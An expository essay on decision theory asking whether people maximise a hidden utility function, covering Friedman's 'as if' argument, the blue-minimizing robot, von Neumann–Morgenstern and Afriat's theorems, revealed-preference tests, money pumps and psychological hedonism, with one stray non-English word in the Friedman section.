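# Do people maximise a hidden utility function? The model and its limits when the brain does not plan consequences

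## What it means to say that people maximise a hidden utility function

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. Economists and decision theorists explain a person's choices by saying that the person has such a function and acts to bring about the highest-scoring outcome within reach. Since people make mistakes and contradict themselves, many writers add that the function is hidden. On this view, each person has a "true" utility function, but error and noise cause their actions to deviate from it.

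A woman at home lights a candle because the power is out. She carries it into the bathroom and flicks the light switch on her way in. The light stays off, as she would have predicted if someone had asked her a second earlier.

We can easily find a utility function that explains the flick. She may have thought there was a small chance that the power had just come back, she may simply like the click, or she may have wanted to end the faint unease she feels when she passes a switch without touching it. But her hand may also go to that spot on the wall whenever she walks into a dark bathroom, without her predicting any outcome. We can't tell which explanation is right from one flick, though further observation would help. If she thought the power might be back, we would expect her to stop once she sees that the whole street is dark, and if she likes the click, we would expect her to flick switches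 at noon too, when she doesn't need the light.

### Preference, outcome and expected utility

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another. Some economists mean by this only a pattern in a person's choices. In ordinary speech, it means a state of mind that helps cause the choice. Much of the confusion about hidden utility functions comes from switching between these two meanings.

An outcome is whatever the utility function scores, which can be a state of the world, a state of the person's own mind, or both. Whether a function fits someone's choices can depend heavily on how finely the outcomes are described. In the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a woman called Emily hesitates between a red mug and a blue one, picks the red almost arbitrarily, and then turns down an offer of £1 to swap it for the blue. If the outcomes are just mugs, no utility function fits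 her behaviour, because equal scores would make the swap worth taking and a higher score for red would have given her no reason to hesitate. If the outcomes also include giving up something she already owns, a function fits easily. Including this is reasonable, since people do care about such things, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

In the notes, an outcome's utility measures how much a person wants it, whatever the reason, so a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save his comrades can be maximising utility. This differs from the usage common until the early twentieth century, when most writers took utility to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain. The definition also doesn't depend on which psychological mechanisms produce motivation. If psychologists found 23 separate factors that influence it, a single function would still represent the whole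 network.

Most actions have uncertain results, so the theory weights each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all the outcomes *o* it might have, of probability times utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

Kaj Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, sets out a case with two options. Action A yields 200 units of utility if one event happens and −200 if another happens instead. Action B yields −500 in the first event and +500 in the second. Put the probability of the first event at 0.6. Then

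EU(A) = 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × (−200) = 40

EU(B) = 0.6 × (−500) + 0.4 × 500 = −100

and a maximiser takes A. At a probability of 0.4 the values become −40 and 100, and the same maximiser takes B. Two people with identical utility functions can therefore choose differently because they hold different beliefs, and an observer who sees only the choices may not be able to tell a difference in belief from a difference in taste.

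To apply the same arithmetic to the woman in the bathroom, suppose her utility function gives light 10 units and subtracts 0.1 for the effort of reaching for the switch. Flicking the switch then raises her expected utility if she puts the chance of light above 1 per cent. If she puts it at zero, as she would have said, the flick is a mistake under a function that scores only light and effort.

### Four claims under one name

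"People maximise a hidden utility function" can mean any of the following.

1. Representation claim: an observer can describe a person's choices as maximising some utility function.
2. Prediction claim: one fairly simple and stable utility function predicts choices that nobody has observed yet.
3. Mechanism claim: the brain produces choices by forecasting outcomes, valuing them and taking the best.
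4. Latent-preference claim: beneath a person's errors lies a coherent utility function, on which the person would act if the errors were removed.

The representation claim can be true even when the prediction claim is false. For example, a person's past choices all maximise a utility function that assigns one to whatever she did and zero to everything she could have done instead. But because this function is fitted to her choices after she makes them, it can't be used to predict what she will do tomorrow.

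A model can predict choices correctly while misdescribing how people make them. Suppose a shopper buys the cheapest coffee every week. She may compare prices, or she may just reach for the yellow packet, which happens to be the cheapest. A utility function that ranks cheaper coffee higher predicts her choices equally well in both cases, but if the yellow packet stops being the cheapest, the function will make the wrong prediction for a shopper who just reaches for yellow.

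The mechanism claim can be true of someone who has no latent utility function. Suppose a man is choosing between a job at a bank and a job at a school. Each time he considers the choice, he forecasts what both lives would be like and values them, as the mechanism claim says. But he prefers the bank on days when he is thinking about money and the school on days when he is thinking about his children. Even if he had all the facts and plenty of time, there might be nothing that made one weighting rather than the other his true one. He would then have no single utility function hidden behind his errors.

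The last claim also does not require all the others. The woman with the candle may have coherent preferences, valuing light and slightly disliking pointless movement, but have failed to act on them because she acted out of habit. The latent-preference claim would then be true of her, even though the mechanism claim is false of her act. This is probably what most people mean when they call the utility function hidden.

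### Friedman's "as if" defence

Economists have long answered the complaint that nobody really calculates expected utilities with an argument Milton Friedman made in a 1953 essay. Friedman held that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts well enough for the purpose in hand, and that its assumptions need not be realistic and usually are not. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later volume of studies, ranks the essay as the twentieth century's most cited and most disputed work on method in economics.

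Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. One could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knew the mathematics of the table, judged every angle by eye and instantly worked out the best line, even though he does none of this. The supposition works because a player who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert. Calculation is even less plausible in Friedman's other example, the leaves on a tree. They don't seek anything, but they lie as if each one sought the most sunlight it could get, given its neighbours. This hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, and less so where something shades that side.

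Friedman applied this to firms. Businessmen do not solve equations for marginal cost, but firms behave as if they did, because the market removes those that stray too far from maximising. The immediate cause of a firm's conduct could be habit or chance. The firm would prosper as long as its conduct happened to match the maximising course, and would otherwise lose resources.

Friedman's argument is, on its own terms, a sound defence of the prediction claim, but it defends little else. A model can predict behaviour without describing its cause. If a utility function правильно predicts what people buy, that is evidence that it works as a predictor, but it leaves open whether anything in the buyer's head forecasts or compares outcomes. Friedman accepted this, so it is a mistake to cite him for the view that people have utility functions inside them. His argument doesn't support the latent-preference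 claim either. A function that predicts that a smoker will keep buying cigarettes does not show that the smoker would still want to smoke if their errors were corrected.

Friedman himself accepted a limit on this defence. He counted the list of circumstances in which a formula works as part of the hypothesis. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, for example, works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather. An "as if" theory of choice needs a similar list. His selection argument suggests that utility maximisation should work well for firms under competition and experts at their game. People face no comparable pressure in how they use light switches, because flicking one in a power cut has no serious consequences.

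Causes also matter for prediction. Friedman preferred the ordinary explanation of the leaves, that they grow where sunlight feeds growth, to the explanation that they act as if they seek sunlight, because the ordinary one belongs to a more general theory. By his own standard, an account of how people actually make choices would be better than the "as if" account wherever it predicted more.

### Planning, and three devices that only resemble it

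The mechanism claim is about planning, which researchers on learning also call model-based choice. A planner forecasts the results of each available action, judges their current value, and chooses the action with the best results. In effect, the planner calculates expected utility, although the calculation may be rough, unconscious and limited to one move ahead. Planning differs from other ways of choosing in how it responds to news. A planner who learns that the power is off will expect the light switch to do nothing, value flicking it less, and keep using the candle without having to try the switch first.

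A thermostat looks purposeful but does none of this. It compares the temperature at its sensor with the dial setting and turns the heating on when the temperature is lower. Engineers call this negative feedback, meaning that the device acts to reduce the gap between a present state and a set one. It doesn't forecast how warm the room would be with the heating on or off, and it has no information about the sun, an open window or the boiler. If the boiler breaks, it keeps signalling for heat. It works because its designers made such forecasts, but the device doesn't contain them.

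The habit of describing purpose in these terms owes much to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a short essay central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would extrapolate an aircraft's track to where it would be when a shell arrived. The predictor forecasts and the thermostat corrects a present error, but neither compares the results of several possible actions and chooses one.

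*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Scott Alexander, 2011) presents a thought experiment about a robot with a camera and a laser. The robot moves forward, scans the scene, and fires at any region where the blue part of the camera signal passes a threshold. Anyone watching would call it a machine for ridding the world of blue objects. But if a grey projector in a room casts a blue hologram five metres in front of itself, the robot fires at the hologram without effect every time it enters, and never at the projector. If the robot is fitted with a lens that inverts colours, it fires at yellow things instead, and nothing in its program makes it resist the lens or correct for it.

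Adding intelligence does not change the robot's behaviour if the intelligence cannot control the laser. Alexander supposes a side module with human-level understanding, which can learn about the robot only by observing what it does. The module might conclude that its goal was to get rid of blue, learn exactly how hologram projectors work, and then watch in dismay as the laser kept hitting the hologram. One could change the utility function to minimise whatever the camera currently registers as blue, with an exception for holograms, but he regards that as overfitting a curve. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and any goal belonged to whoever built it.

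This shows only that people's behaviour could look goal-directed in familiar surroundings and still come from a rule with no goal in it. The way to find out is to change the surroundings so that following the rule and pursuing the goal would lead to different actions. A person who learned about the projector would often unplug it. The same person might flick a dead light switch, so the answer could differ from one act to the next.

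### The argument on LessWrong, 2010 to 2012

The robot appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, during a long-running argument about whether humans have utility functions. Sotala had complained in 2010 that other contributors took it for granted that they do. He granted that one could in principle build an enormously complex function for any person, and he thought the concept useful for designing an AI, which its makers want to be predictable. But he objected that it is a poor model of humans, who are less predictable. Following a 1995 critique by the philosopher Tim van Gelder, he pointed out that classical utility theory treats utilities as fixed and does not explain why people waver or why longer deliberation changes what they choose.

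Sotala's alternative was decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In this theory, a person's attention moves back and forth between possible events while they deliberate. In the example with actions A and B, a moment spent on the first event favours A by 700 units, and a moment spent on the second favours B by 700. These differences add up until the preference for one action reaches a threshold, which is higher for important decisions. The same person with the same payoffs can therefore choose A one day and B the next. The theory still assumes that people anticipate consequences, so it counts more against the idea that they strictly maximise utility than against the idea that they forecast. Sotala noted that even this version kept the payoffs constant.

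Several commenters defended the simpler model with an argument like Friedman's. One said that microeconomics uses a very simple picture of rational behaviour to predict that price ceilings cause shortages. Another commenter replied that it is trivial to predict that demand falls when prices rise. Sotala conceded that utility functions can be a useful simplification in some situations. The two sides were partly defending different claims, because a theory can correctly predict which way a market will move and still be of little use for predicting what a particular person will do next.

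One commenter replied to Alexander that the robot was the wrong kind of example because it did not base its decisions on how they would affect the future. Wei Dai, another contributor, responded with a robot that does plan. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. It behaves just like the first robot. But the real world is not a grid of coloured cells, so even though this robot plans with a utility function, it remains unclear what it wants in the real world.

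Another commenter thought that humans escape the difficulty because we can ask them what they want. A person can say that she is unsure and would defer to a wiser version of herself. The reply was that someone could build a robot to say the same thing and then go back to shooting at blue. By January 2012 the discussion had turned to the brain, when Luke Muehlhauser (2012) suggested in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* that a coherent utility function might lie in the brain's planning system, obscured by systems that need less computation.

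## Formal theory: when choices fit a utility function, and when that says nothing

Two theorems give the exact conditions under which an observer can describe choices as maximising a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved one in the 1940s, for choices between gambles, and Sydney Afriat proved the other in 1967, for purchases at known prices. A person's choices can violate the conditions of either theorem, and then the description is false. But it can be false only if the observer decides beforehand what the outcomes are and which utility functions he will accept, because otherwise he can adjust these to fit a function to anything the person does.

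### Choices between gambles

A lottery, in this theory, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Let L, M and K be lotteries, and let pL + (1 − p)K be the lottery that yields L with probability p and K otherwise. Write L ≺ M if a person prefers M to L, and L ~ M if she is indifferent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms in words, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) sets them out in lottery notation. Together they amount to this:

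- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries, so L ≺ M, M ≺ L or L ~ M.
- Transitivity: her preferences don't run in a circle. If L ≺ M and M ≺ K, then L ≺ K.
- Continuity: a tiny change in probability doesn't abruptly reverse a preference. If L ≺ M ≺ K, then some p between 0 and 1 makes pL + (1 − p)K ~ M.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves her preference between them unchanged. If L ≺ M, then pL + (1 − p)K ≺ pM + (1 − p)K for every K and every p above 0.

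The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that

L ≺ M exactly when EU(L) < EU(M)

where EU(L) is the expected utility of L. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. If U works, then so does aU + b for any positive a, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature.

We can find the function by offering gambles. Suppose a woman would rather spend next week by the sea than at home, and rather at home than at work. Give the sea a score of 1 and work a score of 0. Then offer her a choice between a week at home and a lottery that yields the sea with probability p and work otherwise, and raise p until she is indifferent. If this happens at 0.7, home scores 0.7. We can now predict a new choice. A coin toss between home and work has an expected utility of 0.35, so she should prefer a 40 per cent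 chance of the sea, with work otherwise, which has 0.4. If she takes the coin toss instead, she has broken at least one of the axioms.

In this example we gave the sea the highest number because she preferred it, so explaining her preference by that number would be circular. The theorem derives the utility function from preferences, so it does not explain what produced the preferences.

Participants in *Against utility functions*, a LessWrong discussion, disagreed about how much the theorem assumes. One complained that it is full of hidden assumptions that people constantly violate: that they know probabilities and utilities to any precision, can calculate in time to act, and make a single plan for their whole lives at the start. Another replied that these are assumptions about an agent that calculates with an explicit utility function, and that the theorem needs none of them. The reply is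 correct, but it means that satisfying the axioms is not evidence that a person's brain calculates utilities, because she could satisfy them without calculating anything.

Completeness is hard to check. A person who picks one of two jobs may prefer it, be indifferent, or have no settled view of how they compare, and we can't tell which from a single choice. One way to tell is to add a small bonus to the job she turned down, which should change her choice if she was indifferent. If it doesn't, and neither does the same bonus added to the other job when we reverse the offer, she may be unable to rank them. The axioms also cover every possible lottery, including those nobody will ever offer her, so an observer can catch her breaking an axiom but can't establish by watching her that she satisfies all four.

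### Purchases at known prices

Afriat's theorem needs only a finite record of what someone bought and what everything cost. It rests on the inference that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper prefers the one she bought.

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state this in symbols. On occasion t the shopper faces prices pₜ and buys the basket xₜ, and pₜ · xₛ is what some other basket xₛ would have cost at those prices. Then

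xₜ R xₛ if pₜ · xₜ ≥ pₜ · xₛ

xₜ P xₛ if pₜ · xₜ > pₜ · xₛ

The relation xₜ R xₛ means that she reveals xₜ to be at least as good as xₛ, and xₜ P xₛ means that she reveals it to be strictly better. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles that contain a strict step, in which x₁ R x₂, x₂ R x₃ and so on up to xₖ, and xₖ P x₁.

According to Afriat's theorem, the following three statements are equivalent:

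1. The record satisfies GARP.
2. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases.
3. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits every purchase in the record.

The number uₜ is the utility of the basket bought on occasion t, and λₜ is roughly the extra utility from having one more pound to spend on that occasion. "Strictly increasing" means that more of any good is better. "Concave" means, roughly, that each extra unit of a good adds no more utility than the one before. The second statement is useful because a computer can quickly check whether such numbers exist.

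A shopper's record contains two purchases. On Monday, when apples cost £1 and pears cost £2, she buys 1 apple and 4 pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 apples and 1 pear.

| Basket | Cost at Monday's prices | Cost at Tuesday's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 apple, 4 pears | £9 (bought) | £6 |
| 4 apples, 1 pear | £6 | £9 (bought) |

On each day she paid £9 for one basket when she could have bought the other for £6. Her purchases therefore reveal a strict preference for each basket over the other, which violates GARP.

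No increasing function fits, because on each day she could have bought the other day's basket and spent the £3 left over on more of both fruits. On Monday, £9 would have bought 5 apples and 2 pears, which is more of both than Tuesday's basket. She bought Monday's basket instead, so any function that fits must score it at least as high as 5 apples and 2 pears. An increasing function scores those higher than Tuesday's basket, so it must score Monday's basket higher than Tuesday's. On Tuesday, £9 would have bought 2 apples and 5 pears, which is more of both than Monday's basket, so by the same reasoning the function must score Tuesday's basket higher than Monday's, which is a contradiction.

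Economists often measure how serious such failures are instead of only counting them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a common measure, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To calculate it, we pretend that the shopper had only a fraction e of her budget when we compare baskets, and we find the largest e at which the contradiction disappears. In this example, the contradiction disappears once her £9 shrinks to £6, so she scores two thirds, while a consistent shopper scores 1.

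Such a contradiction doesn't prove that she had no utility function on either day. She may have had a guest on Tuesday who loved apples, or she may have stopped liking pears. The test relies on one function covering both days, so a failure could mean that she was inconsistent or that her preferences changed.

### Passing the test

Suppose that a different shopper faces the same prices with the same £9. On Monday she buys 5 apples and 2 pears, and on Tuesday 2 apples and 5 pears. Each basket would have cost £12 on the other day, so she never turns down one that she could have afforded in order to buy the other. She passes the test. Writing a for apples and b for pears, here are two functions that fit her purchases:

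U(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b − 9 and 2a + b − 9

V(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b − 9 and 2a + b − 7

Under U, both baskets score 0, so she should be indifferent if someone offers her either one free. Under V, Monday's basket scores 0 and Tuesday's scores 2, so she should take Tuesday's. We can't tell from her purchases which function is hers. *Revealed Rationality* notes more generally that many different utility functions may fit the same finite record. Afriat's theorem shows that some well-behaved function exists, but it doesn't identify the person's true one.

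The theorem also shows that no list of purchases of this kind could show that a shopper's real utility function isn't concave. As Dziewulski and colleagues explain, if the record fits some set of preferences under which a slightly better basket is always nearby, it also fits a concave and strictly increasing utility function.

The test may also be very easy to pass, even for a shopper with no preferences. Suppose she spends all £9 on each of our two days but picks the mixture at random, with every way of dividing the money equally likely and fractions of a fruit allowed. She contradicts herself only if she buys fewer than 3 apples on Monday and fewer than 3 pears on Tuesday. Each has a probability of one third, so she fails one time in nine and otherwise looks like a utility maximiser.

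With more goods the test gets weaker still. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two goods in which about 82 per cent of possible choices satisfy GARP. When they add a third good, the share rises to about 95 per cent. They then prove that if the number of purchases stays fixed and prices keep varying enough, the share of behaviour that passes with K goods, A(K), obeys

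A(K) ≥ 1 − C × exp(−cK)

where C and c are positive constants. As K grows, almost everything passes.

Random spending is less likely to violate GARP when there are more goods to choose from. To violate it, a shopper must tilt her spending strongly towards goods that were relatively cheap on some other occasion. If she spreads her money at random over hundreds of goods, the tilts mostly cancel out, just as a thousand coin tosses rarely produce 900 heads. Crawford and Tian also ran simulations calibrated to supermarket scanner data and found a large effect. So if a family's weekly shopping passes GARP, that alone is little evidence that the family maximises anything. Researchers need to compare real shoppers' rate of consistency with the rate that random choice would produce.

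### A utility function for any behaviour

Even the shopper with the contradictory baskets maximises some utility function if we drop the requirement that more is better. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant function fits every possible record. It gives all baskets the same utility, so whatever she buys is as good as anything else she could have bought.

The after-the-fact function gives 1 to whatever a person did and 0 to everything else. It has the same defect, although it looks more informative because it picks out a single best action. It would also fit a falling stone if we counted the directions in which the stone might have moved as its options.

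Tim Tyler defended a version of this construction in the LessWrong argument about human utility functions. He started with any computer model of a person that turns what she perceives into what she does. A new program runs this model, scores the action it outputs as 1 and all other actions as 0, and then outputs the action with the highest score. The new program behaves exactly like the original model, and it chooses by maximising utility. Since this works for any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce, Tyler concluded that a utility function can model every such agent, including humans. In support, he cited *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011), which offers a similar construction for artificial agents.

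Richard Kennaway replied that this was a fallacy. He named the result after the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. He argued that a function that can be worked out only after the action is known can't help the agent choose that action or help an observer predict it. He also noted that Dewey himself had called the construction trivial.

Tyler answered that it wasn't circular, because he started from a working model and then added to it. He also thought it was useful, because if every agent has a utility function, we can compare a person, an animal and a machine within one framework and apply general theorems about maximisers to them all. In the same discussion, Sotala asked for a case where the added step gave us something we didn't already have. He said that if the original model makes all the predictions, we should be interested in that model.

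Tyler is right that the function exists. He can also answer the objection that it is always calculated too late, because a good enough model of a person would let us calculate tomorrow's scores tonight. But Kennaway's objection still holds in a slightly different form. Suppose our model of the woman who flicked the light switch during a power cut is that her hand goes to the switch whenever she walks into a dark bathroom. Tyler's recipe gives flicking a score of 1. The score adds nothing to the prediction, because the model predicts the flick without it.

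By contrast, another function might give light 10 units and subtract 0.1 for the effort of reaching. We need those numbers to predict that she will stop reaching once she is sure the power is off. That prediction is false in her case, which shows that the function has content. The comparisons between agents that Tyler hoped for also need such numbers, because we learn nothing about how the goals of a woman, a cat and a thermostat differ if each scores 1 for whatever it does.

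### How finely to describe an outcome

The same problem can arise with an ordinary utility function if the observer is free to redescribe the outcomes. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, discusses guests with good manners. One won't take the last apple in the bowl but will take an apple when there are two. Another won't take the largest slice of cake. She takes the small slice when offered a small one and a medium one, but takes the medium one if her host adds a large slice.

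If the outcomes are just slices of cake, no utility function fits. The small slice would have to score higher than the medium one to explain her choice from the plate of two, and lower to explain her choice from the plate of three. She has broken a common condition of consistent choice, which is that adding an option a person doesn't take shouldn't change how she chooses among the rest. Her choices still make sense, because she wants as much cake as she can have without looking greedy.

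Sen concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims and values, or social norms. Once we know that the guest wants to avoid looking greedy, her two choices make sense together.

The obvious repair is to put her manners into the outcomes. "A medium slice when it is the largest" is then a different outcome from "a medium slice when a larger one is left", and a utility function fits easily. But this repair weakens the test, and we can count by how much. Small, medium and large slices can appear on a plate in four combinations of two or more. A guest who always chooses the same way from the same plate could respond to those four plates in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 different ways. Leaving ties aside, the number of these patterns that fit some utility function depends on the description:

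| What counts as an outcome | Patterns that fit, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| The slice | 6 |
| The slice, and whether it is the largest on the plate | 10 |
| The slice, and everything else on the plate | 24 |

The middle description allows 10 patterns, including the polite guest's, and rules out the other 14. The last description, like the after-the-fact function, rules out none, because no outcome appears on two different plates and so no two choices can conflict.

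Sometimes the menu changes what a person believes, and then we don't need to redescribe the outcomes. In a 1957 example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner at an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon when he thinks the only other choice is steak, but switches to steak when he hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. He may have reasoned that a kitchen that cooks frogs' legs probably knows how to cook a steak. He wants a good meal in both cases, and the longer menu only makes him think the steak is more likely to be good. The diner and the polite guest have the same pattern of choices, so we tell them apart by learning what they were thinking or by watching them in new situations. For example, if someone had already told the diner that the chef was excellent, the frogs' legs should make no difference to his order.

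Hudík, in *When x Becomes x′*, complains that choice theorists have had no systematic way to decide when two outcomes count as different, and have relied on intuition and modelling skill. Two philosophers did propose rules. One of them, John Broome, held in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods* that we should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Given a choice between home and the mountains, he picks the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to run in a circle. But if it is rational to care about having refused a challenge out of fear, then staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome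 from staying at home after turning down Rome, and the circle disappears.

In 1996, James Dreier wanted a theory closer to David Hume's view that reason doesn't tell people what to want. He distinguished outcomes according to whether the person choosing cares about the difference between them. If Maurice cares about cowardice, the two ways of staying at home count as different outcomes, whether or not he has a good reason to care.

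Broome's rule preserves some of the theory's content, but only by relying on judgments about what it is reasonable to want, which an observer can't infer from behaviour. This suits an account of how people ought to choose better than an account of how they do. Dreier's rule is more useful for describing actual people, but it is easy to abuse, because an observer who credits a person with a new concern every time she seems inconsistent will never find her inconsistent. The observer can guard against this by checking her other choices, which a real concern should also affect. If the guest takes the medium slice to avoid looking greedy, she should take the largest when she is alone in the kitchen. If she still takes the medium slice, that counts against the explanation from manners.

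### Money pumps

The best-known argument that people should satisfy the axioms is the money pump. Suppose a man prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum, and a plum to an apple, and would pay a penny each time to swap a fruit for one he prefers. He starts with a plum. He pays a penny to swap it for a pear, another to swap the pear for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a plum. He now has a plum again and is three pence poorer. A trader could repeat this until the man ran out of money.

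At most, the money-pump argument shows that the man might do better with different preferences, not that he has them. It is evidence about actual people only if those who lose money this way notice and change. That could well happen to a currency dealer, whose mistakes other dealers will exploit within minutes. But hardly anyone regularly deals with a trader who knows their preferences and offers them swaps in the order needed to exploit them. Friedman made the same selection argument about firms, and it has the same limits there.

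The man may also not have lost anything by his own standards, since he valued each swap at more than a penny. To call the whole sequence a loss, we have to give his preference for keeping three pence more weight than his preferences about fruit. Most people in his position would probably agree that they had been foolish, but that's because they care about money and don't care much about plums. One participant in *Against utility functions* similarly argued that much of the force of these arguments comes from assuming that everyone is trying to maximise money. A bookmaker does need to make sure that no customer can exploit his odds, but life in general has no single currency.

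Many everyday preferences also run in circles without harming anyone. People want to sleep, then want to be awake, then want to sleep again. One participant in the discussion imagined a robot car built to drive as many miles as possible, which seeks fuel when its tank is empty but not just after filling up. The car's preferences are consistent because fuel with an empty tank and fuel with a full tank are different outcomes. Another participant pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can apply to preferences over whole histories of the world, so we can't judge a preference for an apple over an orange without knowing what came before and what follows. But if the outcomes are whole histories, the man with the plum isn't inconsistent either, because his second plum comes after two swaps that he enjoyed and is therefore a different outcome from the first.

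The participants tried to draw the distinction with a harder case, a man who wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he is in one. One thought he was inconsistent, because he would not look back happily on all his changes of mind. Another asked how we could tell him apart from someone who truly wants to be in relationships some of the time. The answer was to ask him. If he is comfortable going back and forth, there may be no problem. If he is miserable about it, he may want both intimacy and freedom all along and notice only the one he lacks. This is sensible, but it relies on what he says and feels as well as on his choices, as Sen thought it must.

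A person can also avoid the money pump without having a utility function. The man could refuse any trade that would complete a circle, while still preferring each fruit to the next. In this simple form, the pump also doesn't support completeness. Someone who can't rank two careers doesn't lose money by staying in the one she has.

### What an observer must fix in advance

To test whether someone maximises a utility function, an observer has to state his assumptions before he sees her choices. He needs to define the outcomes, including which differences between them count. He needs to know which options she had and what she believed they would lead to, because otherwise he can explain any odd choice by a belief she might have held. He also has to restrict the function in some way, for example by requiring that more fruit is better, and say how long he assumes it stays the same. If he allows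 for mistakes, he needs to say how many, and work out how often a person choosing at random would pass the test.

Suppose he does this for the woman with the candle. He says that she cares about light and effort, knows the power is off, and will have the same tastes all evening, and he allows her one mistake. He predicts that she will flick the switch at most once. If she flicks it every time she goes into the bathroom, the function he proposed is wrong. He can propose another in which she likes the click, but he then has to predict where else that liking should appear and check whether it does.

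## Counting one's own future feelings as outcomes

When an act looks pointless, people often explain it by adding a feeling to the outcomes. Suppose a man promised his dying mother that he would keep her piano in tune. She has been dead for ten years, nobody plays the piano, and the tuner charges £80 a visit. If the man's utility function counts only money and music, he loses 80 units and gains nothing each time he keeps the promise. But he would feel guilty if he stopped. If avoiding the guilt is worth 200 units to him, he comes out 120 units ahead by paying the tuner, so he is maximising utility.

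Pride, relief and regret can do the same work. The theory allows this, since outcomes can include states of a person's own mind. But someone who explains the man's behaviour this way could mean any of three things:

- Only feelings count. The man ultimately wants nothing except to feel good and to avoid feeling bad, and he pays the tuner because he forecasts that he would otherwise feel guilty. Philosophers call this view psychological hedonism.
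- Feelings count among other things. He wants to avoid guilt, but he also wants to keep his word to his mother, whatever he would feel afterwards.
- A present feeling moves him. When he picks up the phone to cancel the tuner, he feels a pang, and the pang makes him put it down. He doesn't forecast how he will feel next week.

If a present pang of guilt moves him, he isn't planning. The pang stops him from cancelling before he compares any results, as a thermostat turns on the heating because the room is cold now. An observer could still write down a utility function that scores pangs, and it might predict the man's behaviour well. It would fail when his present and future feelings differ. Suppose a doctor offers him a pill that will remove his guilt about the piano from tomorrow. He should take the pill and cancel if he pays the tuner only to avoid future guilt. But if the present pang moves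 him, he may recoil from the pill too, because thinking about taking it brings on the pang.

He would also refuse the pill if he cared about the promise itself. To tell whether he is motivated by the promise or by the pang, we could watch what he does when the tuner's bill arrives on a busy afternoon and he feels nothing in particular.

A present feeling can also be part of a plan. Pezzulo and Rigoli (2011), in *The value of foresight*, note that people seem able to feel pleasure or displeasure just by imagining a future outcome. Someone could use that feeling to judge the outcome. The man's pang would then depend on his forecast and should fade once he believes the pill works.

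### Scoring one's own mind or scoring the world

The outside world can affect a person's decisions only through her mind. Some psychological hedonists conclude that she can judge futures only by the experiences she expects to have in them. If she says that she would die to save other people, they answer that she must expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of her life.

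Peter de Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, replied that this argument confuses the mind that makes a forecast with the mind that appears in it. A planner who imagines several futures can score each one by how much pleasure her future self feels in it, but also by how many people are alive in it, or how many of them have ice cream. She does all of these calculations in her own head, and her preferences can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms whichever score she uses.

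An agent makes her forecasts from sense data, but her utility function can score other things in those forecasts. One commenter objected that a utility function can accept only sense data as inputs, because an agent never has access to anything else. Another commenter gave an example that shows the difference between the evidence and what is scored. Your best friend is dying. If he swallows pill A, he recovers, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died. If you swallow pill B, he dies, but you will believe that he is healthy and living on another planet, and you will sometimes hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. With the same evidence, you choose B if your utility function scores only your future experience, and A if it scores your friend's health.

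The commenter presumed, without a survey, that people would pick A, and he is probably right about most people who love their friends. A hedonist could say that they pick A to avoid guilt, but you wouldn't feel guilty after taking pill B, since you would think your friend was well. For guilt to explain the choice, the few seconds of it before you swallowed the pill would have to outweigh decades of grief.

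Nate Soares mocked this kind of reply with a story about a robot that collects stamps. Some philosophers argue that because the robot knows the world only through its sensors, it can't be pursuing real stamps and must be maximising a stamp counter in its memory. An experimenter then offers the robot either one stamp or an increase of ten in the counter, and it takes the stamp. The philosophers infer that refusing the increase must have a hidden quality, "stampyness", worth more than ten stamps. The experimenter offers to set the counter to its maximum, and the robot still takes the stamp. The philosophers then propose another counter, which measures the stampyness of an action at the instant of choosing, before anyone can tamper with it.

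The robot predicts how many stamps each action would put in its inventory and takes the action with the highest number. Someone could have built a robot that maximised its counter instead, and the experimenter's offers were a fair way to find out which kind it was. The philosophers' mistake was to add a new inner quantity each time a test contradicted them. We can't learn from the story what people score, because nobody can read a person's program as Soares can read his robot's. But the story does show that an agent that knows the world only through sensors can still choose according to what happens outside it.

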